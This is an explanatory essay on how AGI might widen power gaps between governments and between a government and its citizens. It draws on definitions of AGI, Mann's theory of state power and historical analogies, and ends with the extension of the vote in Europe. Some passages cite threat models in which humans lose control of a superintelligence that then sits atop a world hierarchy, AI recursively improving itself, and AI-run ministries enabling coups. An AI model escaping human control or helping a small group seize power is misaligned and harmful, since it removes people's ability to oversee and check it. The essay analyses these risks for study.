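# Governments with AGI and governments without it: whether they would differ in kind, and how to handle the power gap

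## What it means for a government to have AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans across nearly all cognitive work, such as reading, calculating, writing, planning and judging. No government is publicly known to have such a system. Companies are trying to build one, and some of their executives say AGI has already arrived. The political question is what would change if some governments had AGI and others did not.

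Suppose two governments have the same population, national income and armed forces, but one can also run several million AI workers, each about as good as a strong human professional at any task a person could do at a computer. It can assign a hundred thousand of them to last year's tax returns this week and move them to weapons design the next. The other government has only its civil service, universities and contractors. The first government may simply have more of what both have, as it would with a larger treasury, or it may have become a different kind of state.

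AGI can widen two power gaps, one between a government that has it and a government that doesn't, and one between the first government and its own citizens. Either gap can widen without the other. A small state that rents its AI workers from abroad might gain a great deal of power over its own people but none over the country that supplies the workers. Conversely, if every firm and household uses the same AI as the ministries, the country may pull ahead of its neighbours while its government gains little power over its citizens.

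### Which AI counts

The term "AGI" has had a political side since Mark Gubrud first used it in 1997, in an article about military technologies. He meant AI that would be usable in nearly any phase of industrial or military operations that otherwise needs a human mind. Later definitions left out the military, and they differ in ways that matter to a state.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". A government with AGI in this sense could in principle staff most of its economy, and most of its own offices, with machines. But economic value is a better measure for a company than for a state, because a court judgment or a deterrent threat has no market price. The definition also seems to require that the system be in use, since a model locked in a laboratory produces no economic value. OpenAI now relies on the term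 less. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the principles that its chief executive Sam Altman published that year deal increasingly with the present.

The main alternative comes from Google DeepMind's *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), which defines levels of AGI instead of a single threshold. A "Competent" AGI performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, an "Expert" AGI reaches the 90th percentile, and an "Exceptional" AGI reaches the 99th. The comparison group is people who have the skill in question, so a system's work on tax law is compared with that of tax lawyers. Physical tasks do not count, and a system that can do the work is an AGI even if nobody uses it.

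*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) uses the Expert level as its reference point for how AGI would affect government. AGI at that level would give a state much more of what the paper calls cognitive labour, which managers could direct at almost any problem. It would not add police officers, soldiers or road crews, at least until robots can do their work.

Morris and colleagues place OpenAI's threshold higher, at the Exceptional level, which is the 99th percentile rather than the 90th. A ministry with unlimited staff at the 90th percentile could do what ministries already do on a far greater scale. With staff at the 99th, it would also have something like an unlimited supply of leading scientists and strategists, who are scarce even in the richest countries. Two people can therefore agree that a government "has AGI" while having quite different capabilities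 in mind.

Superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans across all fields, is a level above both. Morris and colleagues put it at the top of their scale, where a general system outperforms every human. Their main geopolitical worry is that the first nation to reach this level may gain a substantial military advantage. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, that many people who say AGI nowadays mean superintelligence. Claims about how "AGI" would change the balance of power therefore need to be checked for which meaning they use, because an argument that works for superintelligence may fail for AI that is equivalent to a very large number of good civil servants.

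An AI system's capability also doesn't determine how much a government delegates to it. Morris and colleagues list six levels of autonomy, from no AI, through AI as a consultant that people call on, to AI as a fully autonomous agent. More capable systems make the higher levels possible, but a government can still choose a lower one. Morris and colleagues list concentration of power as an example risk only at the last level.

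### Five ways of having it

"Having" AGI could mean at least five arrangements, and the quickest way to tell them apart is to ask who can switch the system off.

| Way of having it | What the government holds | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|
| Building it | A model that a state laboratory trained and runs on state hardware | The government |
| Owning it | A company, or a copy of its model, that others created | The government, though it may need the company's engineers to keep the system running |
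| Legal power over a company that builds it | The right to give the company orders | The company at once; the government by an order that the company obeys |
| Buying access | A contract | The company, and any government whose law binds the company |
| Running an open-weight model (one whose parameters the developer has published) | A copy of the model | Whoever controls the machines it runs on; the developer cannot recall it |

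The first two give the firmest control, but for the leading models they are the furthest from present practice. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* calls nationalising the laboratories too clumsy and difficult to be realistic, particularly if AGI comes soon. It expects a milder, more gradual process. Officials might first visit the laboratories informally to follow their progress, with an implicit threat of legal action, and take partial or complete control only when AGI looked close. The essay claims no expertise in law or government, so its confident claim that existing statutes would suffice deserves some caution. Its more basic point does not depend on those statutes. A company's staff and leaders live somewhere, and a determined government with jurisdiction there is very hard to evade for long.

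Legal power is still weaker than ownership, because the company can refuse and leave the government to force it to comply. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, describes such a dispute in the United States. In late 2025 and early 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, fell out over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, apparently to punish it, while the armed forces were using Claude to support operations in Iran. A government that owned the model would not have needed to punish anybody, but the US government was at least able to punish Anthropic, which a foreign customer could not do. The article concludes that nobody has yet settled whether firms or the state should govern AI.

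In normal times, buying access to AGI can seem equivalent to having it. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, it charged $40 for every million tokens (units of text) the model writes, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). If one AI worker writes a million tokens a day, a figure chosen for simple arithmetic, a million workers would cost $40 million a day, or about $14.6 billion a year, before the cost of the text they read. Many governments could afford that. It is less clear whether a supplier would have enough chips to fill such an order, or would keep filling it. Segal notes that technology firms could cut weaker states off from data, computing power or models in a dispute over taxes or content rules. A firm's home government may also be able to cut them off without the firm's consent.

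An open-weight model removes that danger, because no one abroad can withdraw a file that already sits on a government's own servers. If the servers are in a rented data centre in another country, though, the owner can shut them off, and even a government with its own data centre depends on a supplier for replacement chips. The copy also stays as it was on the day of the download while other models improve, and how much that matters depends on how quickly followers catch up with leaders. Rival states can run the same published model, and so can the government's own citizens, which makes this the way of having AGI that is least likely to widen the power gap between a government and its citizens.

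### What a government would do with it

A state's power over its own society depends heavily on state capacity, the political science term for a government's ability to carry out its decisions. This includes its ability to tax, gather information, administer and enforce laws. Two countries can pass the same law against tax evasion, but only one may raise any money from it. AI workers would directly affect state capacity, since much of the work of carrying out a law is paperwork. They would not necessarily have the same effect on what a government is allowed to decide.

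In *The autonomous power of the state* (1984), the sociologist Mann gave the standard account of this difference, distinguishing two kinds of state power. Despotic power is the range of actions that rulers can take without routine, institutionalised negotiation with groups in society. Infrastructural power is the capacity to reach into society and get decisions carried out across the whole territory. Mann's example of enormous despotic power is the Red Queen from *Alice*, who can shout for anyone's head and have it. Historical rulers of her type, however, had trouble getting at people once they were out of sight. Modern democracies have little despotic power but a great deal of infrastructural power. Their leaders cannot have an opponent killed, but they can assess and tax almost everyone's income at source, which according to Mann no state could do before about 1850.

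Mann distinguishes four types of state by whether each kind of power is high or low. The feudal state of medieval Europe had little of either. Imperial states such as Rome had high despotic power and low infrastructural power. Today's capitalist democracies, which he calls bureaucratic, are the opposite. Authoritarian states are high on both. Mann puts Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union in this group, though he thinks they probably gave up some infrastructural reach in exchange for their despotic power. Neither mobilised its society in the Second World War as fully as Britain, where rulers had to win people's cooperation. If that trade-off arose because governments needed people to cooperate willingly, a government with millions of AI workers might escape it.

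AGI would first add to a government's infrastructural power, because a shortage of competent staff limits that power. But more cognitive labour is not enough by itself. Bullock and colleagues cite a field evaluation of a government system for detecting tax fraud. The model correctly identified fraudulent firms, and inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist. The tax department then acted late and inconsistently because it had no clear process for following up. An AI that could also follow up would have helped more, but someone would have had to authorise it to do so.

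Mann's history also gives reason to doubt that a stronger state must mean weaker citizens. Infrastructural power grew over the centuries, while despotic power rose and fell with no overall trend. The techniques behind that growth, such as literacy, coinage and faster communication, were available across society. Merchants and dissenters learned to read too, so these techniques did not necessarily shift the balance between the state and everyone else. The same might be true of AGI if citizens, companies and courts could use it on terms similar to the government's. A government that alone had AGI, or had a much better version, would be a departure from that history. Mann adds that greater infrastructural power does make despotic treatment of individuals and marginal groups more likely, even in democracies, so wide access to AGI would not protect everyone equally.

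### Where things stood in late 2026

Private companies, chiefly American ones, build the frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. Segal puts private investment in AI in the United States at more than $109 billion in 2024, against roughly $3.3 billion of federal money for non-defence AI research in fiscal year 2025. As of May 2025 the United States also had about 75 per cent of the world's performance in clusters of AI chips, and China had 15 per cent. The newest frontier model is the one in the cost example, released on 17 November 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* recommends it for users' hardest projects. Zvi reported in the weekly newsletter *AI #195* that it matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on one composite index of capabilities and trailed it by three points on another, but in *AI #197* he judged it intelligent but a step back in many kinds of usefulness.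 InfoCity reports that it reached the "critical" level of cybersecurity risk and is OpenAI's first public model at the "high" level for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI. It is weaker on reliability. By OpenAI's own figure, reported in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), it answered 62.5 per cent of questions correctly on all five attempts in a test that uses real spreadsheets and reports, with questions such as what California's Medicaid programme spent on medical transport.

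People disagree about whether any of these models is AGI. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of the current model, on 3 September 2026, its president Greg Brockman ended a press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Franzen 2026, *Welcome to the AGI era*). Jensen Huang, then the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, also said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) objected on 10 September that neither man had named a definition, a test or a threshold. Test results do not settle the question. On ARC-AGI-3, which puts an AI into unfamiliar environments without instructions, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the testers' neutral software and 99.9 per cent, the figure cited in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that AGI came years ago, with the first large language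 models, whereas Ben Goertzel, a pioneer of the field, found that Astra only did faster what he could already do himself. The essay *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, by a professor of entrepreneurship, calls Anthropic's model "almost" AGI, by the standard of most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. With less than an hour of the professor's time, the model produced a research paper that he thought close to a real contribution, but the paper ran to 182 pages and no human had fully checked it. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a Google paper from May, traces much of the confusion to a lack of empirical grounding and warns that it makes effective governance harder to design. Even a government with full access to a rival's machines would have no agreed test for whether the rival had AGI.

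## When a difference in power becomes a difference in kind

Most differences in power between governments are matters of degree. A state with half its neighbour's income can find an ally, spend a larger share of its income on arms, or wait and grow. If AGI created a difference in kind, this could mean either that such remedies would stop working or that the government with AGI would be free of a limit that had constrained every earlier government. People who say that AGI would "change everything" often conflate these two claims.

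### Four tests

| Test | A difference passes if |
|---|---|
| Limit | a limit that bound all earlier governments disappears for the side that has the technology |
| Substitution | no amount of ordinary resources, such as people, money, land or conventional weapons, makes up for the lack of it |
| Widening | the gap widens by itself, because the lead helps to produce more of the lead, and the side behind cannot reverse it |
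| Relations | dealings between the two sides change form, for example from rivalry among equals to rule by one |

A larger army passes none of these tests, since a rival can usually raise more troops of its own. A technology can pass one test and fail the rest, as the electric telegraph did. Before it, a detailed order could rarely travel faster than the person carrying it. The telegraph removed that limit, but rival governments soon built their own lines, and no state came to rule another because of it.

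The limit test is the easiest to apply because it only requires knowing what the technology does. The widening test requires forecasting how fast the other side can follow. The substitution test requires specifying a purpose, because ordinary resources may make up for the lack of a weapon in one kind of conflict but not in another.

### Steam, the bomb and oil

The gap between industrial and non-industrial states in the nineteenth century comes closest to passing all four tests. In the first Opium War (1839–1842), Britain, with some 27 million people, fought China, with about 400 million. Britain's iron steamship *Nemesis* could tow sailing warships up Chinese rivers against wind and current. China lost, ceded Hong Kong, opened five ports to British trade and paid an indemnity. Nearly all the energy available to earlier governments had come from muscle, wind, water and firewood, and coal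 had freed Britain from that limit.

China's numbers did not make up for its lack of industry. Numbers did not help the Mahdist army at Omdurman in Sudan in 1898 either, where an Anglo-Egyptian force with machine guns and modern artillery killed more than 10,000 soldiers and lost fewer than 50. Ethiopia, however, defeated Italy at Adwa in 1896. Its army was much larger than Italy's and had modern rifles and artillery, many of them from European suppliers. A state without industry could therefore win if others were willing to sell it modern weapons.

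For a time the industrial gap kept widening, because railways and factories made it cheaper to build more railways and factories. But countries that started behind could reverse it. American warships pressed Japan to open its ports in 1853 and 1854, and by 1905 Japan had industrialised and beaten Russia in a war. India had less room to do the same, since its British rulers set its tariffs and did little to protect new Indian industries. Conquest had changed relations from trade and diplomacy to rule by governors, which helped keep the gap open. China, a partial exception, stayed formally independent, though treaties fixed its tariffs and exempted many foreigners from its courts. Most colonies became independent in the three decades after 1945, so even this difference, the largest of the three, did not last.

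Nuclear weapons also removed a limit, because a state with enough of them can destroy another state's cities without first defeating its army. No number of tanks gives a non-nuclear state the same threat. Yet nuclear powers have repeatedly lost wars to enemies that had no bomb. The United States withdrew its troops from Vietnam in 1973, and its ally South Vietnam fell two years later. The Soviet Union left Afghanistan in 1989, and the United States left it in 2021. In these wars, fighters, territory and patience made up for the lack of a bomb, since nuclear weapons are of little use for governing a village. North Vietnam also had the support of two nuclear powers, the Soviet Union and China.

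The bomb meets the other two tests less well. The American monopoly lasted four years, and having warheads does little to speed up the design of new ones. Nine states now have nuclear weapons, and most of the more than 180 without them have kept their independence, some under the protection of a nuclear ally.

Oil has changed governments mainly at home. A government that lives on oil revenue can spend without taxing its people much, so it has less need to bargain with them. The Spanish crown had earlier loosened the same constraint with silver from the Americas. Abroad, oil passes none of the tests. Japan and South Korea grew rich on imported oil, and exporters' income falls when the price does. In 1990 Kuwait's wealth did not stop Iraq from occupying it within days. Even at home the record is mixed. Several Gulf monarchies have lasted, but the shah of Iran fell in 1979 after strikes that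 included his own oil workers. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remained one.

A resource can therefore matter a great deal in one of the two power gaps and hardly at all in the other. The Soviet Union had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads when it broke up in 1991, but they didn't help its rulers against their own population.

### AI as another general-purpose technology

Economists call steam power, electricity and computing general-purpose technologies because many sectors can use them, they keep improving, and they lead to further inventions. If AI is another, then judging by history, it would change the balance of power greatly but slowly, and governments that lag behind would have time to respond.

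The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known version of this case in the essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean trivial. Later that year, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they restated their thesis that a long chain of causes lies between a more capable model and any effect on society, and that both benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when a laboratory develops it.

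Narayanan's slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, which share the essay's title, divide the chain into four stages. Researchers develop a method, such as the language model. Companies turn it into a product, such as a code editor. People begin to use the product, and eventually organisations, laws and habits adapt to it. Something slows progress at every stage. A model that passes the bar exam may still be too unreliable for a lawyer's work, which differs from answering exam questions. Users need time to learn, and dangerous uses have to wait for evidence of safety.

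Narayanan gives the example of factory electrification. Owners who replaced a central steam engine with one large electric motor gained fairly little. The larger gains came decades later, after managers had given each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work. Governments also have to reorganise to gain much from new technology, and they can be slow to do so. Narayanan and Kapoor point to air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the problems this causes have become plain. A tax office with a million AI workers would likewise need records they could read, a law that let them issue penalties and somewhere for taxpayers to appeal.

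Narayanan cites an estimate that, early on, 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI but that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor add that almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 per cent of its users used one on any given day. Those models are now several generations old, so the figures are a poor measure of present use, but they show that hundreds of millions of people can have access to a capability that few of them use.

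If this account is right, the day a government acquired AGI would not resemble the day it first tested a nuclear bomb. *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), by the same two authors, argues that no threshold of capability leads to sudden effects. In their view, a company's announcement that it had built AGI would have no implications for policymakers.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, whom Narayanan and Kapoor name as an influence, applies a similar idea to competition between states in his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). According to *Tomorrow's Electricity*, Wellisz's (2024) review for the International Monetary Fund, Ding finds that one leading economy overtakes another by spreading a general-purpose technology across many sectors. An older explanation, leading sectors theory, credits the country that first dominates the most important new industries.

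Ding tests the two theories by comparing their predictions with three industrial revolutions. If leading sectors matter most, the rising power should pull ahead soon after the key inventions, through a few industries in which it is the main innovator. If diffusion (the spread of a technology beyond its inventors) matters most, the rising power should pull ahead decades later, through growth across the whole economy, even if it did not make the key inventions itself.

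In the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, France had the stronger system of advanced scientific education, but Britain had more people who could build, repair and adapt iron machinery. Britain mechanised widely and pulled ahead. A century later, Germany dominated new chemical industries such as synthetic dyes, yet the United States became the leading economy. American firms had spread machine tools and interchangeable parts from one industry to another, helped by a broad base of mechanical engineers. In the late twentieth century, Japan took the lead in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many observers expected it to overtake the United States. Ding argues that the United States stayed ahead because it used computers more widely across its economy and its universities trained large numbers of people to work with them.

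The Japanese case is especially useful because leading sectors theory would have predicted a change of leader that never happened. But there are only three cases, and the countries differed in much besides how they adopted technology. Ding's theory also covers a narrower question than the one about AGI, because all the countries he compares had the technology in some form. It explains which industrial power came first, but not what happened between Britain and China in 1840, when only Britain had industrialised. The result might look like Ding's cases if several governments had AGI and put it to use at different speeds, but the Opium Wars might be the better comparison if the leaders withheld it from everyone else.

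### The reply that AGI would replace people

Earlier technologies amplified what people could do and left them with work that machines could not take over. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this point by noting that machines took over much of the physical work while people kept the mental work. If machines take over mental work too, it is hard to see what work would be left for people.

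This objection is a particular problem for Ding's theory, which depends on the supply of skilled people, such as Britain's mechanics and the United States' engineers. AGI would itself be a supply of engineers. A country with too few people to adapt AI to its hospitals and arms factories could, in principle, have more copies of the AI do that work. The leader in invention would then also have the means to lead in adoption, whereas in Ding's cases different countries often led in each. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a direct reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, rejects the claims that advanced AI will be slow to spread and that strict speed limits hold back its progress.

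AI might replace the inventors too. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter, on average, as they did from 2021 to 2025. Anthropic argues that, with enough computing power, the trend points towards recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. It adds that "we are not there yet" and that this outcome is not inevitable. The eightfold figure calls for some caution because it measures code rather than discoveries and comes from a company that sells the tool.

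Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. But they do not think self-improvement would be enough, because many of the limits on an AI system lie outside it. For example, a better model still cannot authorise its own drug trial. *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, by Cotra and Narayanan, discusses self-driving cars, which have to meet failures on real roads before they can learn from them. Collecting that experience takes time, and the public may not want to be experimented on. Narayanan also doubts that many tasks are like chess, where people fall behind because they cannot calculate enough. In medical research, the obstacle is often that nobody has the relevant knowledge yet, which faster thinking alone does not supply.

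That answer is stronger for hospitals than for AI research. An AI that studies software can run many of its experiments on the machines it already has, and no patient or regulator needs to approve each one. It would still need chips and electricity, and some experiments would take a long time. But the examples of cars and medicine do not show that AI research would be equally slow.

The two sides disagree partly because they rely on different tests. Those who stress replacement rely first on the limit test, and they have a good case on it. Every government so far has had to find, train and persuade people to do its thinking. A state that wants twice as many engineers must recruit them from elsewhere or wait for a new generation to finish school. AGI, as usually defined, would let a state add competent minds without adding people, though the number it could add would depend on chips and power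 stations.

Narayanan and Kapoor rely mainly on the widening test. If adoption is slow and hard, a lead in capability does not quickly become a lead in power, and others have time to catch up. Ding's work supports them on this point and also bears on the substitution test, because in his cases a skilled workforce made up for coming second in invention.

Both sides could be right about the test they rely on. Steam power freed governments from a limit that all earlier governments had faced, and Japan still caught up. Replacing human workers with AI would lead to a gap that widens by itself only if a further premise holds. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes this premise as part of the "dominance doctrine": once human experts no longer hold research back, the speed of progress depends on how good the best AI is at research, so whoever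 has the best AI also improves fastest and any gap can only grow. The premise may be true, but the loss of human jobs, even every researcher's, would not prove it. A follower could still close the gap through chips, energy or stolen secrets.

The result of the substitution test for AGI depends on how many AI workers a government can run and how good they are. Five million AI workers, each equal to a strong professional and working at human speed around the clock, would put in as many hours as 21 million people on a forty-hour week. China's universities and colleges produce more than ten million graduates a year, so a very populous state could match that effort with people, at a much higher cost. No state could match five hundred million AI workers that way. Superintelligence would be even harder to offset, because a larger number of competent officials would still not produce an idea that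 is beyond all of them.

The strongest claims about the relations test concern superintelligence rather than AGI. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that a decisive advantage gained through superintelligence could take the world from anarchy, in the international relations sense of having no authority above states, to hierarchy. They add that if people lost control of the system, it might end up at the top of the hierarchy. They also acknowledge the sceptics' point that even the most brilliant ideas must still go through procurement and production.

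Amadori and colleagues quote a popular comparison from the paper *Superintelligence Strategy*, which likens a country that alone held superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. The conquest was less one-sided than the comparison implies. Hernán Cortés took Tenochtitlan in 1521 with a small Spanish force and tens of thousands of Indigenous allies, after smallpox had swept through the city. Steel and guns mattered, but so did his allies, neighbouring peoples with their own reasons to fight the Aztecs. Even with a technology gap that wide, the outcome could depend on which side other states took.

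### Why the two gaps can give different answers

The relations test applies differently inside a country. States are formally equal, so one ruling the others would be a new relation between them. A government already rules its citizens, so their relation would change if citizens lost their means of checking it, such as voting it out, suing it or refusing to cooperate.

Suppose every government acquired equally good AGI in the same year and kept it for official use. No state would gain an advantage over another, and the gap between states would fail all four tests. Each government might still gain a great deal of power over its own people, especially if it no longer depended on their work. If instead only one country had AGI and everyone in it could use it, Ding's theory suggests that country would pull ahead of others because the technology had spread so widely, while its citizens might lose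 little power relative to their government.

Evidence that AI spreads slowly through an economy is therefore more reassuring about the gap between states than about the gap between a government and its own people. A government doesn't need to raise national productivity to watch its opponents, and one ministry can adopt a tool faster than a whole economy can. A ministry that answers to a single ruler may also ignore the laws and norms that slow adoption in a hospital. It is uncertain whether the ministry would move fast, since air traffic control is also a public service and has stayed out of date even though few people benefit from that.

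The gap between states and the gap between a government and its citizens also widen in different ways. One state's lead over another could grow by itself only through research and production, which is why the speed of AI research matters so much between states. At home, a government can widen the gap by decree, for example by restricting the models citizens may use or postponing an election it would lose. Citizens can reverse such decisions while courts and elections still work, however far ahead the government's AI is. If those institutions fail first, even a modest technical advantage could keep the government in power.

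## A government that no longer needs its people's work

Governments have always run on people. Someone has to earn the money they tax, carry their weapons and process their paperwork, and anyone who does such work can also do it badly or stop doing it. The strongest argument that AGI would create a difference in kind at home starts from this dependence. It has four premises:

1. Rulers have had to bargain with their people because they needed them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials.
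2. AGI could do that work.
3. A government that stops needing people has less reason to serve or obey them.
4. Votes and rights do not hold for long without that leverage.

If all four are true, AGI would remove a limit on even the worst tyrants, who had to keep enough people fed and willing to serve. This could happen in every country at once, including those that rent their AI from abroad.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make the argument at greatest length. They think people keep their institutions in line explicitly, such as by voting, and implicitly, because an economy or a state that runs on human work has to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and cooperative. They argue that the implicit influence is hard to notice because nobody has ever seen a society without it. In their scenario, which involves no plot or machine rebellion, ministries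 and firms replace people because AI does the work better or more cheaply, and those that refuse lose out to those that switch to AI.

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) describes the same change in terms of incentives. On its account, states and large companies care about ordinary people because people bring in money and because they affect whether those in charge stay in power, by voting or by threatening the regime. AGI would directly remove the first reason. The name comes from the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with mixed economies.

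### Taxes

Kulveit and colleagues look at what citizens contribute to a state through taxes, the security forces and the legal system. Tax is the easiest to put into numbers. In an invented example, a government raises 100 billion crowns a year before AGI, half of it from wages. After AGI it raises 200 billion, but only 5 per cent comes from wages.

| Invented figures, in billions of crowns a year | Before AGI | After AGI |
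|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | 100 | 200 |
| Taxes on wages | 50 (50%) | 10 (5%) |
| Taxes on AI companies | 0 | 140 (70%) |
| Everything else | 50 (50%) | 50 (25%) |
| Wage tax lost if a quarter of workers strike all year | 12.5 (12.5% of revenue) | 2.5 (1.25% of revenue) |
| Extra wage tax from a school programme that costs 4 and raises wages by a tenth | 5 | 1 |
| Revenue lost if the largest AI company, which pays a quarter of the AI taxes, leaves | 0 | 35 (17.5% of revenue) |

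Before AGI, a ruler who cares only about money still funds the school programme, because it costs 4 billion and brings in 5. After AGI, the programme loses 3 billion a year, so the same ruler cancels it, even though the government can afford it more easily now that 4 billion is 2 per cent of its revenue instead of 4. Drago and Laine use schools to answer the common reply that parents will always want human teachers for their children. Parents may well want them, but the state would no longer profit from paying those teachers.

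Workers have also lost most of the bargaining power that striking gave them. The table understates this change, because a real strike before AGI would shut down factories and offices and so cost far more than the lost wage tax. If the company left, the treasury would now lose more than it used to lose from a strike. The government in the example still has to bargain, but with a few companies, unless it takes them over.

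A fall to 5 per cent would probably require capable robots as well as AGI, and some way for the government to tax the owners. Kulveit and colleagues note that workers have received about 60 per cent of American national income for more than a century, through many waves of automation. Without robots, nurses and builders would still earn wages and pay tax on them. Their pay might even rise for a while. In a simplified projection that their paper includes, wages grow as automation begins and then collapse before it is complete.

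Drago and Laine suggest watching where a government's revenue comes from. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. By their figures, oil supplies about 30 per cent of the Norwegian state's revenue and 75 per cent of Saudi Arabia's. The invented country gets 70 per cent of its revenue from AI companies, which is close to Saudi Arabia's share from oil.

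### Soldiers and officials

Security forces connect a government to its people in two ways, according to Kulveit and colleagues. A government cannot do too much harm to the population its soldiers and police come from, because those forces might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Individual soldiers and police officers can also refuse an order. Replacing them with reliable machines would weaken both connections.

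Officials can refuse too, as they did during Germany's Kapp Putsch of March 1920. Paramilitary troops occupied Berlin, the elected government fled, and the army would not fire on the rebels. But senior civil servants refused to follow the new chancellor's instructions, and a general strike cut off transport, water and electricity. The putsch collapsed after four days. If AI had run the ministries and power stations and obeyed whoever held the buildings, the rebels would have had a much better chance.

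Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar make the general argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Coups have needed many people to cooperate, or at least not to resist, and AI that could replace those people might let a very small group seize power and keep it. This argument doesn't depend on wages or taxes. A country where almost everyone still had a job could lose its democracy this way if AI had taken over the few thousand posts from which people could stop a coup.

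The same reasoning gives rulers a motive for caution. Kulveit and colleagues write that AI appeals to governments partly because, if it is successfully controlled, it does not build an independent power base as human officials can. An autocrat who replaces his generals with AI has to fear whoever can change the AI's instructions instead. A general who plots a coup must persuade other officers, each of whom might report him, while an engineer with access to the right system might need no accomplices. Some autocrats may keep human soldiers for that reason, and some will misjudge whether soldiers or engineers are the greater danger.

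The timing also depends on robots. Until machines can guard a palace or clear protesters from a square, a ruler needs people with guns, who can refuse orders. The ruler might need fewer of them if AI helped find opponents before they gathered.

### Law

Citizens can use laws to act against the state, and Kulveit and colleagues point out that people write, interpret and enforce those laws. An official who thinks a rule makes no sense in a particular case can apply it leniently, and a judge can rule against the government that appointed her. If AI did this work, that discretion would pass to the system and whoever configured it. Kulveit and colleagues also worry that AI-drafted law could become so complex that nobody could use it without AI help.

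The dependence argument is weaker for courts than for taxes or security. AGI could make the law easier to use, since many people who cannot afford a lawyer now might be able to afford an AI one. Rulers also have reasons to keep courts even if they don't need workers. Investors want someone to enforce contracts, and a company that pays a large share of the country's taxes is well placed to demand it. These pressures protect businesses better than they protect protesters. Several authoritarian states already run dependable commercial courts while their judges do what the ruling party wants in political cases.

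### Why elites shared the vote

The claim that rulers bargained with people because they needed them can be checked against history, and the best-studied case is the extension of the vote in Europe. Britain's elite controlled Parliament in 1830 and gave up part of that control in 1832, 1867 and 1884. This affected the elite's finances, as taxes rose from about 8 per cent of national product in 1867 to almost 19 per cent in 1927. Why did the elite agree to share power?

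*Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that Western elites extended the vote because they feared revolution. In their model, a rich minority rules a poor majority. In most years the poor could not revolt successfully, but occasionally they could, for example during a slump. The rich can then hand out money or extend the vote. Handouts are cheaper, but the poor know that they will stop once the danger has passed. The vote lets the poor keep taxing the rich in quiet years too.

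A small calculation with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose redistribution is worth 10 a year to a poor household, and that the household values next year's income at 95 per cent of this year's. With the vote, it receives 10 every year, which is worth 10 ÷ 0.05 = 200 today. Without the vote, it receives 10 now and again only in years when revolt is possible. If the chance of that in any later year is q, the promise is worth

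10 + (0.95 × q × 10) ÷ 0.05 = 10 + 190q.

The promise of handouts is worth 29 to the household if the poor can revolt one year in ten, and 181 if they can revolt nine years in ten. If a revolution would be worth 100 to the household, the promise is enough to prevent one when the poor can revolt nine years in ten. When they can revolt only one year in ten, it is not enough, so the elite has to offer the vote.

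Oddly, this means a well-organised working class may be less likely to get the vote, because its constant pressure makes promises of handouts believable. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, which had the largest socialist party in Europe, built a welfare state before it became a full democracy. As evidence for their account of Britain, they cite the unrest before each reform, such as the Swing Riots of 1830 and the Hyde Park riots of 1866, and what politicians said at the time. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the first reform, told Parliament that he was "reforming to preserve, not to overthrow".

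In this model, each person's income comes from their own land, skills and capital, so the result doesn't depend on the rich needing the poor as workers. The poor have leverage only because they can seize what the rich own. The model therefore supports a narrower claim than the dependence argument does, namely that rulers shared power with people who could overthrow them. Security forces run by AGI would remove that threat even if everyone kept their job. In the calculation, if these forces cut the value of a revolution from 100 to zero, the elite would have no reason to offer anything.

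Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, tested the theory statistically. Because it is hard to measure how threatened an elite felt, they used revolutions in other countries as a proxy, reasoning that an uprising next door encourages rebels and alarms rulers. Across two samples of European countries between 1820 and 1938, each additional revolutionary event went with a rise of two percentage points in the share of men who could vote in neighbouring countries, and with 75 per cent higher odds of a major reform. They controlled for income, education, urbanisation and war, among other things. Some unmeasured cause could still explain the pattern, but by their estimate it would have to be 2.5 to 5.9 times as strong as everything they measured.

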